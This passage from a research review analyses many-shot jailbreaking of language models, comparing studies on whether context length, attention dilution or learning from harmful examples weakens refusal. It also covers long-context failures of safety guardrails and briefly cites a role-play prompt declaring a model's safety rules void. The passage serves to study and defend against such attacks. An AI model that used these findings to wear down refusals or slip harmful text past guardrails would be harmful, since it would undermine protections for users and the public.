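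The result also holds for other models. The correlation for the probabilities was 0.98 in Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.98 in Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It was 0.96 on a harmless task in which the examples classified the sentiment of financial news with the usual labels swapped. For personas that the model already tended to adopt, it was 0.87.

However, steering worked only in one or a few layers, had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, and broke down at high strengths, where the answers drifted towards chance. The held-out data differed in steering strength, so the cross-validation shows that the formula can predict the effect of strengths missing from the fit, but not that it can predict the effect of much longer prompts. None of the experiments tested whether a model would refuse a harmful request.

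Additivity also doesn't show that examples and steering act through the same mechanism. Any two influences that feed separately into the same final score will add up in log-odds. If a long prompt weakened a refusal signal, and this signal were one term in the score, steering would shift the resulting curve in the same way. A side experiment by Bigelow and colleagues also complicates the case for a shared mechanism. When they scaled steering vectors to equal length, those computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than those computed from a single question. They had expected otherwise and don't explain the result.

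### How much a power law can prove

A power law is expected if the model learns from the examples, but it is also a natural result of dilution, so it does little to favour one explanation over the other. The share of attention on any fixed span falls roughly as 1/n if the other tokens draw similar attention. If the strength of refusal depended on that share, the NLL of a compliant answer could follow a power law without the model learning anything from the shots.

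Averaging can even produce a power law when nothing inside the model changes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* examines one such law, for repeated attempts at a problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average chance that all k fail is 1/(k + 1), a power law. The paper finds that real success rates have the long tail of very hard problems that this effect needs, both for mathematics problems and for jailbreaks on HarmBench. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its results lacked an overall power law. Many-shot curves are also averages, taken over requests.

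The exponent could in principle be more informative than the power law's shape, but dilution and Bayesian theories can both accommodate a range of exponents. Simple dilution suggests an exponent of 1, and the exponents Anthropic measured varied. A dilution theory could still allow for this variation because attention scores can change with prompt length and refusal need not depend linearly on attention.

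Two of the tasks provide better evidence of learning than the curve does. Anthropic's insult dataset consists of harmless questions, and a model that had lost its ability to refuse would answer them politely. On the personality questions, weaker refusal might push the answers towards chance, but it wouldn't produce the psychopathic answer almost every time, because that answer is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the rest. In both cases, the model must be learning something from the examples.

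The cause is most uncertain for malicious requests, which matter most, because the same argument doesn't work for them. The helpful-only model that wrote Anthropic's shots answers such requests without being shown how, so weaker refusal would be enough to explain why Claude 2.0 complied. Much of the fall in NLL on long answers also probably reflects their style and length, so Claude 2.0 could have produced the power law by learning the style from the shots, but complied for some other reason.

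Several experiments could separate the explanations:

- **Mixed shots.** On the Bayesian account, refusals among the shots count as evidence against compliance. If a refusal carries as much weight as a compliant answer, 96 compliant shots and 32 refusals are worth 64 compliant shots, and the worked example gives a success rate of 6% instead of 97%. Under pure dilution, the refusals would take up attention like any other text, and success would barely change.
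- **Curves for single requests.** If each request follows a sigmoid with its own crossover, the power law comes from averaging. If each request follows a power law, something inside the model has to account for it.
- **Disabling heads.** Researchers could switch off the attention heads that a model uses to learn harmless tasks from examples. A shared circuit implies that the jailbreak should weaken to a similar degree.
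- **Restoring attention.** They could also hold the attention on the harmful request at its short-prompt level while adding shots. If dilution is the cause, refusal should return.

A simpler test is to replace the harmful shots with safe or meaningless text of the same length, which requires no access to the model's internals.

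## Is it the length of the context or the content of the examples?

Kim and colleagues ran this kind of substitution test on open models and concluded that the length of the context is the main factor in the attack's success. Their results do show that a prompt can weaken refusal without any harmful examples. But in their tables, prompts of equal length often had very different success rates, and several features of the experiments could have made harmful examples look less effective than they are.

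### The experiments

Each prompt had an instruction at the top, a block of examples or other text in the middle, and a harmful request at the end. The main experiments used six chat models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and the 7B, 14B and 72B versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Kim and colleagues filled the middle block with increasing amounts of text, up to about 128,000 tokens, using the following materials:

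- Harmful questions and answers from public datasets, in three versions that needed 128, 512 or 2,048 shots to fill the context.
- Harmful questions and answers on a single topic, such as crime or privacy.
- Safe questions and answers, or an equal mix of safe and harmful ones.
- One harmful or one safe example, repeated up to 512 times.
- Ordinary prose, taken from essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham.
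- "Lorem ipsum" text, either as continuous prose or arranged as questions and answers.

To choose the requests, the researchers gave candidate requests to Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o with no examples and dropped those that got an answer, which left 50. They ran every condition five times, with the examples in a different order each time, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

They also compared a safe instruction that asked for a helpful chatbot, a role-play instruction that told the model it was an unrestricted AI whose safety rules no longer applied, and an explicit jailbreak prompt.

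### Three phases, or one

Kim and colleagues saw the early peak, the decline and the late rise with both adversarial instructions. Under the role-play instruction, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 70B rose from 3% with no shots to 49% with two. It stayed below 5% from 16 to 256 shots, then reached 88% at 512.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the explicit jailbreak prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with no shots, on none with 64 shots, and on 97% again with 512. For most of the range, adding examples of harmful compliance made the model refuse more. The jailbreak prompt sits at the start of the context, so it may lose influence as more text follows it. Dilution would then protect the model by weakening the attack. Alternatively, the harmful examples may make the hostile purpose easier to recognise. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

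Under the safe instruction, the first two phases almost disappeared. No model complied with more than 10% of requests at 256 shots, which is about 64,000 tokens. At 512 shots, the compliance rate was 92% in Qwen 2.5 7B, 78% in Llama 3.1 70B, 22% in Qwen 2.5 14B and 4% in Qwen 2.5 72B, and the two smaller Llama models refused everything. The late rise was large in only two of the six models, and nearly all of it came between 256 and 512 shots. This looks more like a failure near the limit of the context window, perhaps connected with token positions, than a gradual accumulation of evidence or loss of attention.

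### Equal length, different numbers of shots

Adding shots normally makes a prompt longer, so the usual many-shot curve cannot separate the two. Kim and colleagues separated them by building sets whose shots averaged about 1,000, 250 or 64 tokens. They report that success followed the length of the context, and that the density of shots affected only the point at which the decline began. In Llama 3.1 70B with the role-play instruction, the success rates were:

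| Approximate length | Long shots | Medium shots | Short shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 6% (8 shots) | 2% (32 shots) | 68% (128 shots) |
| 32,000 tokens | 2% (32 shots) | 4% (128 shots) | 23% (512 shots) |
| 128,000 tokens | 88% (128 shots) | 85% (512 shots) | 80% (2,048 shots) |

The bottom row is good evidence for their conclusion, because using sixteen times as many shots changed the success rate by only eight percentage points. Qwen 2.5 7B also complied often at full length with all three sets, although its rate fell from 92% with 128 long shots to 64% with 2,048 short ones.

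At 8,000 tokens, however, the short shots succeeded more than ten times as often as the others. With the number of shots held at 128, success was 68% at 8,000 tokens, 4% at 32,000 and 88% at 128,000. Neither context length nor the number of shots predicts the result by itself. The comparison is also imperfect, because the short shots had much shorter answers and came from a different sample of examples.

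### Equal length, different content

The next table gives success rates at the full length of about 128,000 tokens, again with the role-play instruction. The top row shows the rate with no examples or filler.

| Content | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| 512 harmful shots | 87% | 14% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 85% |
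| 512 safe shots | 71% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 33% |
| 512 mixed shots | 50% | 1% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| One harmful shot, repeated | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 79% |
| One safe shot, repeated | 8% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 85% |
| Essays | 68% | 16% | 9% | 9% | 0% | 15% |
| Meaningless prose | 18% | 27% | 7% | 7% | 5% | 95% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10% | 12% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 76% |

The content affects the success rate. If only length mattered, each column would be roughly constant below the first row, but the rates for Qwen 2.5 7B run from 4% to 87%. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 15% of requests after essays and 95% after meaningless prose, though neither text contains a pattern of compliance to copy. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the success rate was lower with every kind of content in the table than with no content.

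Much of the evidence that harmful content is unnecessary comes from shorter prompts. At about 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 91% of requests after essays, 47% after meaningless questions and answers, and 45% after safe ones, but only 2% after harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 44% after essays, 6% after safe examples and none after harmful ones. These results count against any theory in which the model must see harmful compliance before it will comply. They also count against the claim that content hardly matters, because at this length the choice of content changed the 70B model's compliance rate by up to 89 percentage points.

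Kim and colleagues propose a general tendency to respond. This would explain why safe questions and answers work, but not why essays worked better, since essays contain no assistant responding to anything.

### Why harmful examples may have looked weak

All the experiments on content used the role-play instruction, which the researchers chose because it showed the three phases most clearly. But that instruction is already a jailbreak, so the experiments partly measured which kinds of text leave an existing jailbreak intact. Essays may interfere with it less than harmful dialogues do. A fair test of the examples themselves would compare safe and harmful shots under the safe instruction, but the published comparisons of content don't include this test.

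The Llama results are also hard to interpret because, as Kim and colleagues note, Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. If that training taught the models to treat a series of harmful dialogues as a warning, harmful shots would do worse than filler for reasons that have little to do with how the attack works on models without such training.

To check the effect of training, the researchers repeated part of the experiment on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been instruction-tuned. Harmful shots produced more harmful answers than safe shots, as in-context learning predicts. Instruction tuning reversed this order by making the model less vulnerable to harmful shots and more vulnerable to safe ones. This is probably the most informative comparison in the paper, but instruction tuning changes far more than resistance to many-shot attacks. A base model also has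 no training in refusal, so a low rate of harmful answers after safe shots may only mean that it continued the harmless pattern of the examples.

Results from two other models support the same conclusion. At full length, Qwen 2.5 7B complied most often after harmful shots, then after safe ones, and much less often after meaningless questions and answers. Researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with Google's safety filters switched off, and 512 varied harmful shots gave a success rate of 31%, compared with 13% to 16% with no examples. The rate was 3% for one safe example repeated 512 times, 1% for one harmful example repeated 512 times, and below 1% for the longest prompts made of essays. Varied harmful examples were the only material tested on Gemini that kept the success rate above the no-example level in very long prompts.

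Even Llama 3.1 8B seems to have learned something from harmful shots. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answers fell steadily as shots were added, but the success rate stayed close to zero. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust NLL. The model may have learned only the style of the answers.

Some weaknesses in the measurements affect all the materials alike. The researchers kept only requests that models had refused in short prompts, so under a similar instruction the success rate started near zero and had almost no room to fall. A few borderline requests could then make any change of prompt look like an attack. This can't explain success rates of 80% or 90%, but it could explain many of the low ones.

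The judge is a bigger worry at the longest lengths. The researchers tested the judge, GPT-4o, on 500 question-and-answer samples from existing datasets, and it was 96% accurate. They told it that the queries were nearly always harmful and asked whether the model had accepted or rejected them. After 128,000 tokens, a model that can no longer follow the conversation may write something useless without refusing, and the reported accuracy does not show how the judge would score such an answer.

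The success rates also rise and fall sharply as shots are added. With shots about privacy, the rate in Llama 3.2 3B was 84% at four shots, 0% at eight, 100% at 256 and 0% at full length. The standard deviations at those points were below one percentage point, but they cover only the five orderings, not the choice of examples or requests. With 50 requests and a true rate of 50%, the sampling of requests alone gives a standard error of about seven points. Such large swings suggest that particular prompts had idiosyncratic effects, so a single cell in these tables is less reliable than a pattern across several.

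### Does variety matter?

Anthropic's topic experiment indirectly tests whether length or content matters. Shots on varied topics worked on deception requests, but shots about discrimination alone failed. Length cannot explain this difference unless the discrimination answers were much shorter.

Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from variety, and they suspect that the novelty of Anthropic's examples explains the disagreement. They add that if the attack does depend on novelty, it is less practical than it seems, because new harmful material is hard to produce at scale.

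But the single-topic and mixed-topic sets in their own comparison also differed in novelty. For the single-topic sets, they added questions from five more datasets that lacked answers, and used an uncensored model to write them. The mixed-topic set of 512 shots used only existing answers. The single-topic shots were also about half as long, so roughly twice as many fitted into the same space. Either difference could have hidden a benefit from mixing topics.

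Success rates varied widely between sets of examples. At about 32,000 tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, the six single-topic sets succeeded on 32% to 100% of requests, while the mixed-topic sets succeeded on 6% with medium-length shots and 0% with short ones. At full length in Qwen 2.5 14B, the single-topic sets succeeded on 32% to 72% of requests, compared with 14% for the 512 mixed-topic shots. This fits the idea that novel answers are more effective, but more shots, or shots more similar to some of the requests, could have had the same effect.

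Repeating one example is a cleaner test of whether variety matters. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 512 different harmful shots succeeded on 87% of requests, while one harmful shot repeated 512 times succeeded on 4%, with the same context length and nominal number of shots. A model that infers a general rule from examples should respond like this, because hundreds of copies of one dialogue give little evidence of how the assistant treats other requests. In Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were much closer, at 85% and 79%, but the rate for the repeated shot had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across runs. Reordering identical examples changes nothing, so presumably the runs repeated different questions and the choice of question affected the result.

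Shots that resemble the request can also make the attack more effective. In Anthropic's separate replication on HarmBench, shots from the same category as the request raised the success rate, especially when the prompt contained few shots. The researchers describe the effect as modest, and they had to reuse requests to build those prompts because HarmBench has too few in each category.

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tested open-weight models with different mixes and orders of safe and harmful examples, and also concluded that the two are not interchangeable. The effect of the safe examples depended on the model and on its preference training, the stage in which developers train a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. It also worked differently from the way models copy the format of examples. Safe examples are therefore unlikely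 to act as a weaker version of harmful ones or as neutral padding.

### The relevance and position of padding

Another way to test the effect of length is to pad the prompt with text that contains no examples, so the model has no pattern of compliance to learn. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared padding with benign text on the subject of the harmful request and padding with irrelevant HTML code. As the context grew, the relevant text raised the jailbreak success rate on HarmBench requests from 24% to 59% in Llama 3.1 8B. Irrelevant text of the same length had much less effect.

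Their explanation is that the model attends to relevant text, which spreads its attention away from the harmful request, but largely ignores irrelevant text. This is a form of attention dilution that depends on how much attention the other text draws, not on how many tokens it contains. Passages on the same subject might instead make the request look educational, or they might help the model produce a more complete answer, and HarmBench's classifier counts only answers that fulfil the request. HTML also differs from prose in ways other than relevance.

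The position of the request mattered too. In contexts of about 20,000 tokens, Shah and colleagues moved the request from the beginning to the end while keeping the surrounding text the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, both the success rate and the share of answers without a refusal fell steadily as the request moved later. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a request in the middle had the lowest success rate but the highest share of non-refusals. The model seems to have missed the request there, so it neither refused nor did anything harmful. Counting those non-refusals as successes would wrongly classify them as jailbreaks. If only length mattered, the results would be the same at every position.

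*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested models as agents, giving them harmful tasks that required several steps with simulated tools and adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to either 10% (according to the abstract) or half its initial level (according to the main text). GPT-5's stayed consistently high. The same padding therefore raised refusals in one model and lowered them in another, which no general rule about length would predict.

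Lower refusal did not always mean more harm, either. Grok's performance on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. The padding's relevance and position also had different effects than in chat prompts. GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks more successfully with unrelated fiction than with relevant Wikipedia articles. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost ability faster when the padding came after the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

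Newer models do not seem to lose their safety training just because a prompt is long. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models generally refused harmful requests stated explicitly in the context.

### A factorial experiment

None of these studies varies context length, the number of shots and their harmfulness independently under a neutral instruction. A factorial experiment, which tests combinations of these variables, could do so with short shots and neutral prose to fill the rest of the context. At about 60 tokens per shot, 128 shots fit into 8,000 tokens. Researchers could then test 0, 8, 32 and 128 shots, either all safe or all harmful, at lengths of 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. That makes 21 conditions per model, because there is only one zero-shot condition at each length.

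The safe and harmful shots would need to match in length and format and cover equally varied topics. Researchers would keep them directly before the request, so that their distance from it stayed the same as the prompt grew. They would need at least two kinds of filler, because essays and meaningless prose gave different results in Llama 3.1 70B. They would also need to test harmless requests at every length, to tell a loss of safety from a loss of competence.

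A simple model of the results would be

log-odds of success = λ(L) + s log₂(1 + n) + h log₂(1 + m)

Here L is the length of the context, n is the number of shots, and m is the number of harmful ones. The term λ(L) takes a separate value at each length, so it can capture a sudden rise near the limit. The coefficient s measures the effect of shots in general, and h the additional effect of their being harmful. Each simple account predicts a different pattern:

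| Cause of success | More filler, no shots | More safe shots, same length | Harmful shots instead of safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Success rises | No change | No change |
| A learned habit of answering | No change | Success rises | No change |
| Learned harmful compliance | No change | Little change | Success rises |

The causes could also combine, with length weakening refusal and so making each example more persuasive. Adding examples would then have a larger effect in long contexts than in short ones, and the equation would need an interaction term. Using 200 requests instead of 50 would make moderate interactions easier to detect, because the standard error at a 50% success rate would fall from about 7 percentage points to 3.5.

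Finally, the experiment needs two copies of one base model with the same instruction tuning, except that only one is also trained on refusals of many-shot attacks. If this refusal training explains the Llama results, h should be positive in the copy without it and close to zero or negative in the other. If safe shots work better than harmful ones in both copies, the explanation is wrong, and Kim and colleagues' doubts about the role of harmful content will be much harder to dismiss.

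## How could a long context weaken a safety signal?

Essays and meaningless filler contain no examples of harmful compliance for the model to copy, so if they weaken refusal, they must do so some other way. Less information about the request may reach the tokens where the model begins its answer, or the information may reach them but have less effect alongside the other information there. We can roughly estimate the size of each effect with simple arithmetic.

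### Attention dilution

Suppose an attention head gives each of the m tokens in a harmful request the same score, and gives each of the n other tokens a score that is lower by D. The softmax turns a score s into a weight proportional to e^s, so a request token gets e^D times the weight of any other token. The request's share of the attention is

share = m e^D / (m e^D + n)

If a request has 20 tokens and the gap is 5, each request token weighs as much as 148 other tokens, and the whole request weighs as much as about 2,970. The request's share is 75% with 1,000 other tokens, 23% with 10,000, and 3% with 100,000. To keep the share constant over that range, the gap would have to nearly double, growing by ln 100, or about 4.6.

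In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that attention must lose some sharpness as the context grows. If the highest and lowest scores in a context of n tokens differ by at most δ, no token can receive more than e^δ/n of the attention, and in a transformer with a finite vocabulary the scores stay within a fixed range. They ran Google's Gemma 2B and 7B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found that the difference between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 and 5.8 across the attention heads. A gap of 5 is therefore plausible for an average head, though a little generous, because these figures compare the two extremes.

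Some heads had far wider spreads, up to 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger one. With a gap of 14.8, a 20-token request would still receive 99.8% of the attention among 100,000 other tokens. The proof shows that every head eventually loses focus, but some may do so only at lengths beyond any current context window.

A model can learn to compensate for dilution if its design allows it. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) trained a small model that could multiply its attention scores by a different factor at each context length. The factors it learned grew roughly as the logarithm of the length, as the formula requires. Standard attention has no such factor. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) sharpened the attention of Llama 3.1 8B without retraining it, and the model became less accurate at answering questions from documents. Adding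 a factor to a finished model is therefore not a clean test of dilution.

The formula fits one set of measurements reasonably well. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-4B to find a single error in a log of bank transactions. As the log grew from 512 to 9,560 tokens, the average share of attention on the error fell from 46% to 4%, and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%. With a fixed gap, the formula also predicts a fall in attention from 46% to about 4%. It is less accurate in between, predicting 15% at 2,536 tokens, where the measured share was 22%. We should expect some disagreement, because the measurements average over all heads and the formula describes only one.

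### The effect of the surrounding text

The gap depends on what the other tokens are. Gao and colleagues measured it in the heads that Llama 3.1 8B uses to retrieve information, comparing the passage that held the answer with other passages. The gap was about 7 to 10 for a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 for passages on the same subject as the question. For a 20-token request, gaps in these ranges give very different shares:

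| Other tokens | Gap of 2.5 | Gap of 5 | Gap of 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 75% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 23% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 50% |

A small amount of related text causes most of the loss. If 10,000 of the 100,000 tokens have a gap of 2.5 and the rest have a gap of 8.5, the request's share falls from 50% to about 2%. Accuracy followed a similar pattern in one test of Qwen 2.5 7B at 128,000 tokens, where replacing the first tenth of the filler with related passages caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

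Because tokens' scores vary, a longer context is also more likely to contain a token that outscores the relevant one. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, modelled the scores of competing tokens as random draws from a normal distribution. In this model, the highest of N scores grows roughly as √(2 ln N) standard deviations. N counts only serious competitors, which may be far fewer than the tokens in the prompt. Variation also increases the competitors' combined weight, because a score above the average adds more weight than a score equally far below it removes. With a standard deviation of 2, the combined weight is on average about seven times what it would be if every competitor had the average score.

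In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) kept length fixed and changed only the surrounding text. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had to recall a number stated once in the prompt. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, its accuracy stayed at 96–100%. When the filler was instead made of statements in the same format as the original, some giving a different number for the same item, accuracy fell to 11–21%. Across five small models, attention on the original statement explained 35–58% of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of the length explained 2–8%. These are correlations from a single artificial task, and Liu did not intervene on attention.

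The loss in Qwen 2.5 1.5B stayed near zero until attention on the target fell to about 35%, then rose steeply. If refusal had a similar threshold, a smooth decline in attention could produce a sudden jump in successful attacks. So the jump that Kim and colleagues saw between 256 and 512 shots is not by itself evidence against dilution.

### Attention to other harmful text

It may seem to follow that harmful shots should be the best diluters, because they resemble the request more closely than essays do. But a head's output also depends on what it picks up from the tokens that gain attention. Let h be the average contribution of the request tokens to the refusal direction, and b the average contribution of the others. The head's total contribution is

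signal = share × h + (1 − share) × b

With benign filler, b is close to zero and the signal falls in proportion to the request's share. With harmful shots, b may be nearly as large as h, so the signal can stay strong even when the head gives the request little attention. If dilution is the only mechanism, benign text on a similar subject should therefore weaken refusal most. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that relevant padding was more effective than HTML code. It could also help explain why Llama 3.1 70B complied far more often after 8,000 tokens of essays than after as many tokens of harmful examples.

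The same equation limits how well a reasoning trace can restore a weakened signal. Bansal and colleagues use an inequality of this form to show that a generated token can carry no more of a target's signal than the share of its attention that it places on the target. If the other tokens contribute nothing, further reasoning cannot restore the signal unless some step attends to the request again.

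A model that attends too little to a request should struggle to answer it, yet a successful jailbreak produces a relevant and often detailed answer. For dilution to explain jailbreaks, it has to affect the heads that feed refusal more than the heads that carry the request's content. This is possible because gaps differ so much between heads. At 100,000 tokens, a refusal head with a gap of 2.5 would give the request 0.2% of its attention, while a content head with a gap of 8.5 would give it 50%. But no general property of softmax makes refusal heads the weaker ones, so researchers would have to measure this in each model.

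### Feature interference

To estimate how much noise other features add to the refusal signal, suppose that the signal has strength 1 and that k other features are active at the same strength, in random directions in a space of d dimensions. The overlap between two random directions has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d. Variances of independent terms add up, so the combined noise has a standard deviation of

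noise = √(k/d)

At a width of 4,096 dimensions, which is common for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the noise is about 0.22 when 200 features are active and 0.49 when 1,000 are active.

This noise raises the reading as often as it lowers it. If a model refuses whenever the reading exceeds 0.5, halfway between a harmless request at 0 and a harmful one at 1, then with 200 other features it would answer about 1% of harmful requests and refuse about 1% of harmless ones. With 1,000, both figures would be about 16%. However strong the noise became, the average success rate of harmful requests across many contexts could never exceed 50%. Random interference would therefore make refusals erratic rather than move the model steadily towards compliance, and it cannot explain success rates of 80% or 90% that persist across varied contexts. A test with only one filler text could still be misleading,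 because requests that follow the same text would share much of the noise, and the model might misjudge them all in the same way.

Interference steadily weakens the refusal signal only if the overlaps are negative on average. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.016 in size, which can be positive or negative. If the overlaps with the refusal direction averaged −0.005 rather than zero, 200 features would contribute −1 and cancel the signal completely. A bias too small to notice in any one feature could therefore disable refusal if the context activates enough features that share it.

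Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, suggests how such a bias could arise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported preliminary evidence that superposition may be linked to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues found that superposition was enough to make models vulnerable to them in artificial settings. The attacks a search algorithm found in those settings matched those they had calculated from the overlaps between features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that interference is small on ordinary inputs but can be significant in the worst case.

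An optimised attack selects changes whose overlaps add up. Essays and "Lorem ipsum" are not selected this way, so their interference should be closer to random. Superposition therefore explains optimised suffixes better than it explains padding. Harmful shots fall in between, since nobody has optimised them against the model's features, but they may all activate the same few features of a compliant assistant.

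The random estimate may also be too high. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, the most important features sometimes got their own dimensions, and nonlinear steps could filter out small amounts of noise. Safety training might similarly keep the refusal direction from overlapping much with other features.

### Normalisation

A refusal component can keep its size and still lose influence. Most current language models rescale the activation to a standard size before each attention layer and each multilayer perceptron. If the refusal component has size r and the rest of the activation has size R in perpendicular directions, the refusal component after rescaling is proportional to

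r / √(r² + R²)

With r at 10 and R at 30, the value is 0.32. If R doubles to 60 and r stays at 10, the value falls to 0.16, and the later layers receive about half as much of the refusal signal.

Extra features have this effect even when their interference is random. The combined length of k unit-strength features in nearly perpendicular directions is about √k, so going from 200 to 1,000 features increases it from 14 to 32. After rescaling, a refusal component of strength 1 is less than half as large as it would be with 200 features. Rescaling shrinks the interference noise by the same factor, so it doesn't worsen the signal-to-noise ratio. But the loss of strength always weakens the refusal signal, whereas random noise can raise or lower it, so the loss could cause a steady decline in refusal.

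However, rescaling shrinks every existing feature equally, including any that favour answering. Refusal becomes less likely only if the refusal signal has to reach a fixed level to take effect, or if the new features themselves push the model towards answering.

### Do longer contexts activate more features?

Interference and normalisation both depend on whether a longer prompt activates more features, or stronger ones, at the final token. This is an open question, and the nearest evidence concerns ordinary text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) took activation vectors from the same position in many different texts, scaled them to equal length, and calculated the average squared cosine similarity between them. One divided by this average gives an effective number of dimensions, so an average of 0.01 corresponds to 100 dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the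 effective number of dimensions rose steadily with position.

Lubana and colleagues conclude that activations become denser as context accumulates, but they measured how much activations vary between texts, not how many features each activation contains. This variation would also rise if each activation had the same number of features but drew them from a wider range. Because the method scales all activations to equal length, it cannot show whether the rest of the activation grows, which is what matters for normalisation. The experiment also did not examine the template tokens at the end of a jailbreak prompt, whose activations may behave differently from those of words in running text.

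There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that length alone adds much interference. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens with unrelated features, each feature arrives at only 1/n of its strength. The combined noise is about 1/√(nd), which falls as the context grows. Interference increases only if the model gathers many features from the context and keeps them strong. That might happen when it tracks a long and varied conversation, but repetitive filler contains few distinct features to gather.

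### What each account predicts

These accounts make different predictions about a fixed request as the context grows:

| Cause | Attention on the request | Refusal component at the final token | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dilution | Falls in the heads that feed refusal | Falls along with attention if the other text is benign | Refusal fades, fastest with benign text that resembles the request |
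| Random interference | No consistent change | Same average, but more variation between contexts | The model answers some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones |
| Interference in a shared direction | No consistent change | Average falls | Refusal fades, but only with content that activates the relevant features |
| Normalisation | No consistent change | Same size, but a smaller fraction of the whole activation | Refusal fades as the rest of the activation grows |

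To test whether normalisation weakens the refusal signal, researchers need to report the refusal component both as a raw projection and as a fraction of the activation's length. The effect would appear only in the fraction, but the fraction can also fall because the refusal component itself has shrunk, so the raw projection is needed to rule that out.

Repeating the harmful passage as the filler grows tests attention dilution more directly. This increases m along with n, so the share stays the same in a much longer prompt. *LongGuard* (2026) applies this test to safety guardrails, models that screen text for harmful content, and finds that repetition reverses the loss of attention.

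## Has dilution been measured inside models?

Researchers have measured attention dilution most thoroughly in guardrails. In reasoning models, they have shown that the refusal component falls as the reasoning trace grows, but the evidence that lost attention causes this is weaker. There are hardly any measurements for many-shot jailbreaks, and it is less clear what dilution would mean there, because nearly all the text in the prompt is harmful.

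### A harmful passage in benign text

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu placed short harmful and harmless prompts and responses from 17 safety benchmarks in contexts of 256 to 32,768 words, then had guardrails classify the whole text as safe or unsafe. The surrounding text came from Wikipedia, excluding any part that a guardrail flagged on its own. The researchers tested 15 guardrails, counting the strict and loose settings of two Qwen models separately.

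To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, the researchers also filled the whole context with copies of the harmful passage. The table gives average recall, the share of harmful texts that the guardrails flagged:

| Content | 256 words | 32,768 words | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in benign text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| Harmful passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

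Most of the loss therefore depends on the benign text. The smaller fall in the second row must have another cause, and the researchers suggest the limits of the context window and unfamiliar token positions. But repetition is an imperfect control, because hundreds of copies also give a guardrail hundreds of chances to detect the harm, so length alone could cause a loss of more than 18 points.

The averages combine very different results. Recall fell from 86.4% to 0.1% in WildGuard 7B, but only from 83.7% to 68.9% in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B. At the longest length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs contained no readable verdict and the scoring counted each as wrong, so some of its errors were not misjudgements.

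Accuracy on harmless passages fell by only 1.3 points on average. This supports dilution over random feature interference, which would have raised false alarms as well as misses.

Two other results are hard to explain with the simplest version of dilution. Benign text on a similar subject should compete hardest for attention, and Shah and colleagues found that it made the best padding for a jailbreak. In *LongGuard*, however, guardrail recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with related Wikipedia text than with random text. The researchers suggest that related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to the risk, so it may add to the safety signal while also drawing attention away from the harmful passage.

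When the length and the harmful share stayed the same, guardrails also detected harmful passages more often at the beginning or end of the context than in between. For user prompts, this gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at 16,384 words.

### From attention to the verdict

The researchers then measured attention in six of the guardrails. They took it from the last input token, where a guardrail produces its verdict, and averaged it over all heads and layers. The harmful passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the benign context grew 128-fold, but rose with repeated passages.

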